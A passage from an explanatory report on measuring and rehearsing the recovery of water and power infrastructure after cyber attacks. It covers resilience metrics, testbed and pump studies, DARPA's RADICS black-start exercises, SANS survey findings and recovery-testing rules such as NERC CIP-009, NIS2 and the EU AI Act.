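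*An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures resilience in distance instead of time and applies the idea to networked microgrids, among other systems. Its introductory example is a solar-powered rover with enough charge to travel 9 kilometres. The rover can reach a charging point after 7 kilometres and then continue for 17 kilometres past other charging points, or reach one after 8 kilometres and continue for 27. A water utility could use the same two distances to plan tanker routes when some filling points are out of service.

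Other researchers use "resilience" to mean something closer to robustness. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the largest disturbance that a system can tolerate from a given starting state and still meet its specification. A full reservoir can lose 9 megalitres before it reaches the firefighting reserve, so over 24 hours it can tolerate a steady shortfall of 0.375 megalitres an hour. If the reservoir starts with only 9 megalitres in it, it can tolerate 0.25 megalitres an hour. This figure helps in deciding how much water to store, but it does not measure recovery time. An owner who reads that a product has high "resilience" should ask which of these quantities the supplier measured.

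### Indicators from a solar panel and a water pump

Aghazadeh Ardebili, Martella and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Critical Infrastructures Security management and governance*, used three of the simpler measures on a very small physical testbed, a single 20-watt solar panel with motors that turn it towards the sun. In a simulated attack, false clock signals made the system behave as if it were night, so the panel moved to its rest position and produced much less power. They repeated the attack twice on the same day, after an anomaly detector had learned from the first attack.

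| | First attack | Second attack | Third attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recovery time (minutes) | 105 | 30 | 20 |
| Lost functionality | 1.8168 | 0.0657 | 0.0069 |
| Lowest performance | 1.36 | 1.29 | 1.19 |

The recovery time fell by four-fifths and the lost functionality fell almost to zero. The study reports that all the indicators improved, but the lowest performance got slightly worse each time. An area measure alone would not have shown this. The study gives no units for the last two rows, so it is hard to say how much the difference matters. These are also best-case results for a detector, because the second and third attacks were copies of the one it had just encountered.

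*Resilience in Cyber-Physical Infrastructures* (Aghazadeh Ardebili, Boscolo and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, draws on a literature review and help from 12 experts to rank five indicators by their usefulness for infrastructure that includes AI. The probability of a disturbance ranked first, followed by energy self-sufficiency, lost functionality, recovery time and, far behind, the lowest performance level.

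Plants should not use this ranking to decide what to measure. The criteria included cost, ease of management and whether software can automate the calculation, so a high rank partly reflects convenience. The top two indicators describe how often problems occur and whether a site has its own power, and neither measures recovery. Recovery time ranked fourth, though the 2024 study had identified it as the most important indicator a year earlier.

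The 2025 study then applied the indicators to 152 days of public data from a water pump. The pump broke down seven times, from ordinary failures rather than attacks. The results show how much depends on definitions.

For one long pump failure, the researchers calculated a recovery time of 175.5 hours, from the first disturbance until the motor's power use was stable again. The longest repair in the pump's log, apparently for the same failure, took about 140 hours. The log stops counting when the repair ends, so it leaves out about a day and a half. The sensor data were noisy, however, so the researchers had to fit a smooth curve to them to determine when the pump was stable.

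On average, the pump broke down on 4.6 per cent of the days in a month, but a failure that lasted almost six days counted as one day. The seven repairs took 241 hours in total, or 6.6 per cent of the whole period.

The pump scored zero for energy self-sufficiency because the data contained no record of a battery or generator. The site may still have had one, so the entry should have been "unknown".

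The researchers also found no accepted threshold for how much lost functionality is too much. They suggest comparing each failure with the best-handled one. A waterworks can use a better standard, since it can calculate how much water it can lose before the reservoir falls to its reserve level.

### Attack strength, brief lows and rare incidents

Ligo and colleagues object that the area under the curve mixes the quality of the system with the strength of the attack. In the model, if the attacker of the original plant gives up after three hours instead of six, the area ratio rises from 0.65 to 0.77, even though the plant has not changed. The owner would get the same score by halving the damage rate. The damage rate M has a similar weakness, since it may be low either because the plant is strong or because the attacker is clumsy.

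One proposal is to plot service against the attacker's cumulative effort instead of time, so that an owner can compare two systems after the same amount of effort. The idea is sound, but effort is hard to measure. After a real attack, the owner doesn't know how many hours the attacker spent, and an hour of work with AI tools may achieve far more than an hour without them. The measure also has no clear meaning when nobody is attacking, as Ligo and colleagues point out. In a test, the owner can avoid these problems by using the same simulated attack every time. After a real incident, the owner can at least describe the attack alongside the score.

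A high average can also include a short but dangerous drop in service. A water main that loses all pressure for half an hour and works normally for the rest of the day has an area ratio of 0.98, the same as one that runs at 98 per cent all day. Customers would not notice the steady 2 per cent reduction, but a total loss of pressure could let dirty water into the pipes through leaks. Similarly, a ten-minute power cut lowers the daily ratio by less than one per cent but could kill a patient whose ventilator has no battery. Reporting the lowest level of service and the time spent below the required minimum would reveal these drops.

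Combining several services in one score can hide the failure of one of them. Ellis and colleagues suggest a root-mean-square average, which squares each score, averages the squares and takes the square root. Suppose a waterworks pumps its normal volume all day but treats none of it. It scores 1 for volume and 0 for quality, so its combined score is √((1 + 0) / 2) = 0.71. A plant that scores 0.65 on both gets only 0.65, although it has delivered some safe water and the first has delivered none. For services that people need at the same time, the lowest score is a better summary than any average.

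The scarcity of real incidents is the hardest problem to fix. Few plants suffer a serious attack, and public accounts often lack the numbers needed to measure recovery. Investigators of the Polish attacks described the outage at the smaller heat and power plant as short but gave no duration. In Ukraine, customers had electricity again within hours, but the power companies were still operating under constraints two months later, so the recovery time depends on whether one measures customers' supply or the companies' operations.

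Recovery times also vary too much for an average to be very informative. The seven repairs of the water pump took between 41 minutes and 140 hours, with a mean of 34.5 hours and a median of 15.7 hours. These were ordinary failures of a single machine. Attackers choose their targets and timing, so recovery times after attacks probably vary even more.

Tests can supply more data, but Ligo and colleagues note that attacks staged on live systems are usually one-off exercises, which rule out statistical conclusions. A few repetitions help little. If a plant meets its deadline in all five of five tests, the true chance of missing it could still be as high as 45 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An owner with so little data should publish every result, including the worst, and leave out the average.

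### The figures to report

A short list of figures can describe the curve well enough for someone else to judge the recovery, though a single score cannot. The table gives a minimum set, filled in for the example station 24 hours after the attack.

| What to report | Example station |
|---|---|
| Service measured and its normal level | Treated water pumped, 1 megalitre an hour |
| The attack | Most pumps disabled, one of them still broken |
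| When service fell, began to improve and reached the target | Hours 0 and 4; target not reached |
| Lowest level | 0.3 megalitres an hour |
| Time below the emergency minimum of 0.75 megalitres an hour | 8.5 hours |
| Level regained, and how long it has lasted | 0.9 megalitres an hour, for 14 hours so far |
| Lost service and the period measured | 6.6 megalitres in 24 hours |
| Reserves left | 5.4 megalitres in the reservoir, falling by 0.1 an hour |
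| How the plant is running | Under PLC control, with the demand forecaster off |
| Comparable incidents or tests | None |

Staff should record when they detected the attack and when they isolated the plant, because those times show which part of the response was slow. They should also record how the plant is running, because a plant where exhausted staff work the pumps by hand can deliver as much water as one with a restored controller, but not for as long.

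The owner can then compare the figures with the recovery target, which was to pump 1 megalitre an hour within nine hours and never have less than 3 megalitres in the reservoir. At hour nine the station was pumping only 0.8 megalitres an hour, so it missed the target for pumping. The reservoir is still above its minimum, but it will fall below it at hour 48 unless staff repair the last pump or the town uses less water.

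## Rehearsing recovery and requiring it by law

The example waterworks had not tested its recovery before, so it found out only during an attack that it would miss its nine-hour target. A rehearsal could have shown this while the pumps were working. According to SANS, most organisations track how quickly they detect and contain an attack, but far fewer track how long restoration takes.

### Four kinds of rehearsal

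In a tabletop exercise, a leader describes an attack step by step, and staff explain what they would do. Nobody touches any equipment, so the exercise cannot interrupt the service. At the waterworks, it might reveal that two departments are counting on the same network specialist, but it cannot show whether a backup will load or how long the PLC takes to restore.

The results of these exercises also depend on who takes part. SANS reports that organisations are almost twice as likely to show real engineering readiness when engineers, operators and field technicians join or lead the exercises, though well-prepared organisations may be more likely to invite them. Even so, an exercise for office staff alone leaves out the people who know the equipment's faults.

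A bench test is a more direct check of a backup. A technician loads the backup onto a spare PLC, which shows whether the file, licence, cable and spare work together, and times the job to help with planning. If one device takes 50 minutes and the plant has five devices but only one laptop, restoring them all takes 4 hours 10 minutes, slightly longer than the waterworks' plan allows. But a bench test can miss errors that involve the real plant. The old control program that misreads the new level sensor would load normally on a bench where a dial replaces the sensor.

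Isolating a live site reveals undocumented dependencies, but it can interrupt the service. The waterworks can limit the risk by starting with a full reservoir, posting a crew in the pump house, and agreeing to reconnect if the level falls to 9 megalitres. At that point, the town would still have six hours of water above the firefighting reserve.

The most complete rehearsal is a full rebuild on a testbed, a working copy of the plant that staff can wipe and restore while specialists attack it. Few utilities could afford one. *Cyber–Physical Resilience* (Longo, Aghazadeh Ardebili and colleagues, 2025) recommends large digital twins for testing resilience, which would avoid the expense of duplicating physical equipment. However, a twin built from outdated drawings would reproduce their errors.

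The table compares the four, with invented staffing figures for the waterworks.

| Rehearsal | What it can show | What it leaves out | Staff days | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Unclear authority, conflicting plans | Whether the equipment and backups work | 8 | False confidence |
| Restoring one device on a bench | Whether the backup loads, and how fast | The rest of the plant | 1 | Narrow scope |
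| Isolating the live site | Hidden dependencies | Whether staff can rebuild | 20 | Possible loss of service |
| Full rebuild on a testbed | Total recovery time, even under renewed attack | Differences between the testbed and the plant | 150 | Cost |

Any of these can make a plan look better than it is. Staff know when an announced test begins, so the measured recovery time leaves out the two hours that the waterworks allows for detection. The owner can add those two hours to the measured time, or start the test without warning on a night shift.

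### DARPA's grid-restart exercises

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran some of the most ambitious public rehearsals between 2017 and 2020. Its Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS) programme developed tools for a black start, which is restarting a dead grid without outside power, during a cyber attack. The programme aimed to restore electricity within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*.

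T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* notes that RADICS assumed the attack had succeeded and used live power in its exercises. In the scenario, the attackers still had access and kept disrupting the restart. BloombergQuint's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid* reports that this could extend a blackout from hours to weeks, because operators could never be sure that a repair would hold.

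The first two exercises took place in research laboratories, according to Defense One (2018). DARPA then moved them to Plum Island, New York, where researchers had built miniature substations with equipment and settings that real utilities use. Power lines joined the substations into a "crank path", in which a generator starts one substation, which then powers the next. Volunteers from utilities had to bring power along this path to a critical building while a team of specialists attacked them.

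The exercises grew harder over time. In 2018, two mock utilities had to synchronise their systems, CyberScoop reported. By the sixth exercise, three utilities had to join their grids to supply critical customers, according to the Information Trust Institute's *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* (2020). The seventh and last exercise took five days in October 2020, and many people took part remotely because of the pandemic.

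One lesson from the programme described in DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) was that operators need a second way to see the state of the grid. If an attacker makes a dead substation look live on the control screen, operators won't try to restore it. The researchers' solutions included backup sensors and a balloon that scanned for electromagnetic signals to find where power was flowing, according to E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test*.

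Repeated testing also improved the tools. One sensor used machine learning to detect unusual software in a controller from its radio emissions. In its first exercise, the sensor was too fragile for field conditions and not tuned well enough for real-time use. By the last exercise, it was warning the teams of possible attacks. Researchers had operated the tools in earlier exercises, but utility staff and the National Guard also ran them in the last one.

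Responders still had no built-in way to extract evidence from grid devices, so one team designed a physical port for it. Engineers who lost their control software also had to spend days or weeks modelling the grid by hand before they could restore it safely. A prototype from Carnegie Mellon University cut this to minutes on an ordinary laptop.

DARPA concludes that the RADICS tools can detect threats on the grid. Its account doesn't show how much time the tools save, because it gives no restoration times and no comparison with crews who lacked them. Energy Cast's *Intelligence Island* quotes a programme consultant who called the first two days of an exercise "chaos" for the utilities and said the utilities improved as they began using the technology. They were also gaining practice, which may explain part of the improvement. RADICS ended before attackers had AI agents to help them, but DARPA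 expected the US Department of Energy to take over the testbed design and exercise format.

### What operators expect

Most plants have never faced a test like this, so the figures on their readiness are mainly estimates by their own staff. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that only 15 per cent of the 696 practitioners in a 2026 SANS survey said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent did not know.

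In the same survey, 34 per cent of respondents had experienced an incident affecting their control systems in the past year, up from the 21.5 per cent that OPSWAT quotes from the previous SANS report. Of these incidents, 72 per cent caused downtime. Organisations detected only 41 per cent of them within 24 hours, compared with more than half in each of the two previous years. Even detection within 24 hours may be too late for a plant with a nine-hour recovery deadline.

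SANS also asked a smaller group of security leaders what would happen if attackers took over the whole office network. All who answered expected their plants to keep running, 38 per cent indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62 per cent temporarily by hand.

The leaders' answers differ strikingly from the practitioners', but the two groups answered different questions. A plant that cuts off an infected office can still have a working SCADA system, whereas the practitioners had to imagine losing central control. "Temporarily" may also mean less than 48 hours. The leaders have nevertheless done little testing to support their confidence. Only 14 per cent reported routine technical validation, such as searching the control network for intruders or staging safe mock attacks, and 43 per cent described this work as ad hoc or missing major elements. They require IT security staff in 83 per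 cent of their tabletop exercises, but plant managers and frontline staff in only 58 per cent.

Of the organisations that test their plans at least once a year and have fully integrated cyber recovery into their general recovery planning, 46 per cent expect to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27 per cent of all respondents. This group has at most about 111 respondents, because only 16 per cent of all respondents have fully integrated their planning. Even at that size, the 46 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

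The comparison does not show that testing caused the difference. Organisations that test every year may have more money, more engineers or simpler plants. All the figures are self-assessments. Testing might even lengthen an organisation's estimate, because staff discover the missing licence and add three hours. To measure the effect of testing, researchers would need to time recoveries at similar plants before and after those plants began regular exercises.

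Other answers suggest what a rehearsal should include. At 68 per cent of the organisations, losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create severe operational risk, so an owner should run some tests without the most experienced person. If their main automation vendor disappeared, 58 per cent of the organisations would be down within a year and only 10 per cent could operate indefinitely.

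Recovery can take longer than a day. In its 2025 survey, SANS found that nearly one in five incidents took more than a month to remediate. This does not directly contradict the estimates above, since a plant may restart long before its staff finish cleaning up.

### What binding rules require

CI Fortify is voluntary, but some owners also have legal duties to prepare for recovery. The most detailed are in the North American standard for grid recovery plans, which applies to computer systems that the grid's operation depends on. Owners must have a plan for each system that the rules class as high or medium impact. The testing requirements in the new version, NERC's *CIP-009-7*, are narrower:

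- Owners must test the plans for high-impact systems, and for medium-impact systems at control centres, at least every 15 months. A paper drill or tabletop exercise is enough.
- At the same interval, they must check that a sample of their recovery data is usable and matches the current configuration.
- For high-impact systems, they must also carry out an operational exercise at least every 36 months, in an environment that represents the real one.

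A real recovery can replace any of these tests. Owners then have 90 days to record what they learned and update the plan.

The standard sets no maximum recovery time, so an owner who tests on schedule can comply fully even if the test shows that recovery would take three weeks. It grades violations partly by how late a test was, and testing after 19 months is a severe violation. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the new version and ten other standards in March 2026, in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). They take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Until then the previous version applies, with the same test intervals.

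The European Union adopted NIS2, its cybersecurity directive, in 2022. Article 21 requires energy, water and other essential organisations to take measures that include backup management, disaster recovery and crisis management. They must also have procedures for assessing whether these measures work, but the directive sets no interval for recovery tests. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many missed the deadline.

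The critical-entities directive covers hazards such as floods and sabotage, and leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. Operators must have a resilience plan that includes recovery, and must consider exercises to prepare staff. Governments had until July 2026 to identify the operators it covers. An operator's duties begin ten months after it receives notice, so some will start only in 2027. A waterworks normally too small for NIS2 comes under it if the government names it as critical. Longo and colleagues find gaps in liability and in how consistently countries apply and enforce these policies.

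The EU's AI Act treats recovery as part of robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and lets developers achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so these plans are optional. For utilities, the high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned controller that could flood a pump house might qualify, but a demand forecaster probably would not. The robustness requirement falls mainly on the company that supplies the system.

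The Act originally set August 2026 as the date these duties would apply to infrastructure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, so owners should check the current date before writing it into a contract.

| Rule | Recovery plan | Recovery test | Recovery time to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-009 | Required for high- and medium-impact systems | Required every 15 months for most of these plans, with a fuller exercise every 36 months for high-impact systems | None |
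| NIS2 | Backup and disaster recovery required | Owners must assess their measures, but choose how | None |
| Critical-entities directive | Required for hazards outside NIS2 | Owners must consider exercises | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Optional way to achieve robustness | No recovery test specified | None |

A rule could require each owner to calculate a recovery deadline from the plant's physical process, since no single deadline would suit every plant. The owner would also have to rehearse the recovery and report the measured time to the regulator. The regulator would have to check the calculation, because an owner could otherwise choose a deadline that is easy to meet.

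### Proposals for stronger rules, and objections

American industry groups have also called for stronger rules. In November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* argued that operational resilience should become a central aim of US policy on AI security. It drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic cybersecurity, the use of AI to defend control systems, and resilience during disruptions. Among other things, the coalition wants stronger requirements for secure product design, protection for old equipment that owners cannot patch, and more funding for poorer utilities, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

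Greig reports that the coalition had asked CISA a month earlier for binding rules on control systems that federal agencies own. More than 8,000 buildings that those agencies use, including laboratories and hospitals, have automated power, water and access controls.

The coalition's members have a commercial interest in such rules, because many of them sell security products or industrial equipment to the utilities that would have to comply. Its founders were Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Leaders Launch Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition* (2022). Microsoft, NetRise and Schneider Electric joined a few months later (OT Cyber Coalition, 2022). The recommendations may still be sound, but legislators should also ask the utilities what compliance would cost.

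Cost is the main objection for small utilities, because much of the cost of a test doesn't depend on the number of customers. A yearly programme of tests that costs $40,000 would add 50 cents a person in a town of 80,000, but $80 a person in a village of 500. In the United States, the water industry and Republican-led states defeated the Environmental Protection Agency's first attempt at cybersecurity rules. The Cipher Brief's *The Urgent Cyber Threat That Few in Washington Understand* reports that experts say the agency has far too few staff to support tens of thousands of utilities. A government could reduce the burden by requiring only bench tests from the smallest utilities and paying for a regional team that brings spare equipment to each of them.

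Tests can also cause the outages they are meant to prevent. John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that operators cannot isolate some old systems without serious operational problems. He considers the coalition's advice sound but 15 or 20 years late, and says such recommendations are often made without considering how hard it is to change old equipment.

The owner can weigh the risk of a test against its benefit. Suppose a live isolation test has a 1 per cent chance of causing a six-hour outage that would cost the town $0.2 million an hour. The expected harm is $12,000. If the lessons would halve a 100-hour outage after a real attack, they would save $10 million, so the test is worthwhile if the yearly chance of such an attack exceeds about 0.12 per cent. This leaves out the staff's time, and a plant that has already fixed its main weaknesses would gain less. Where an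 outage could kill someone, the owner should use a testbed or wait for a maintenance shutdown.

Mandates may also produce compliance only on paper. Under the North American standard, meeting notes can serve as evidence of a tabletop exercise, and browsing a backup's contents can help show that the data are usable. An owner of a medium-impact control centre could therefore comply without restoring any device and record that there were no lessons to learn.

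Requiring a timed restoration would make this harder, but fines for slow results would encourage owners to choose easy tests, with a full reservoir and the best crew on duty. A regulator would learn more by letting owners report a slow recovery without a fine and penalising those who skip a test or leave a known fault unrepaired.
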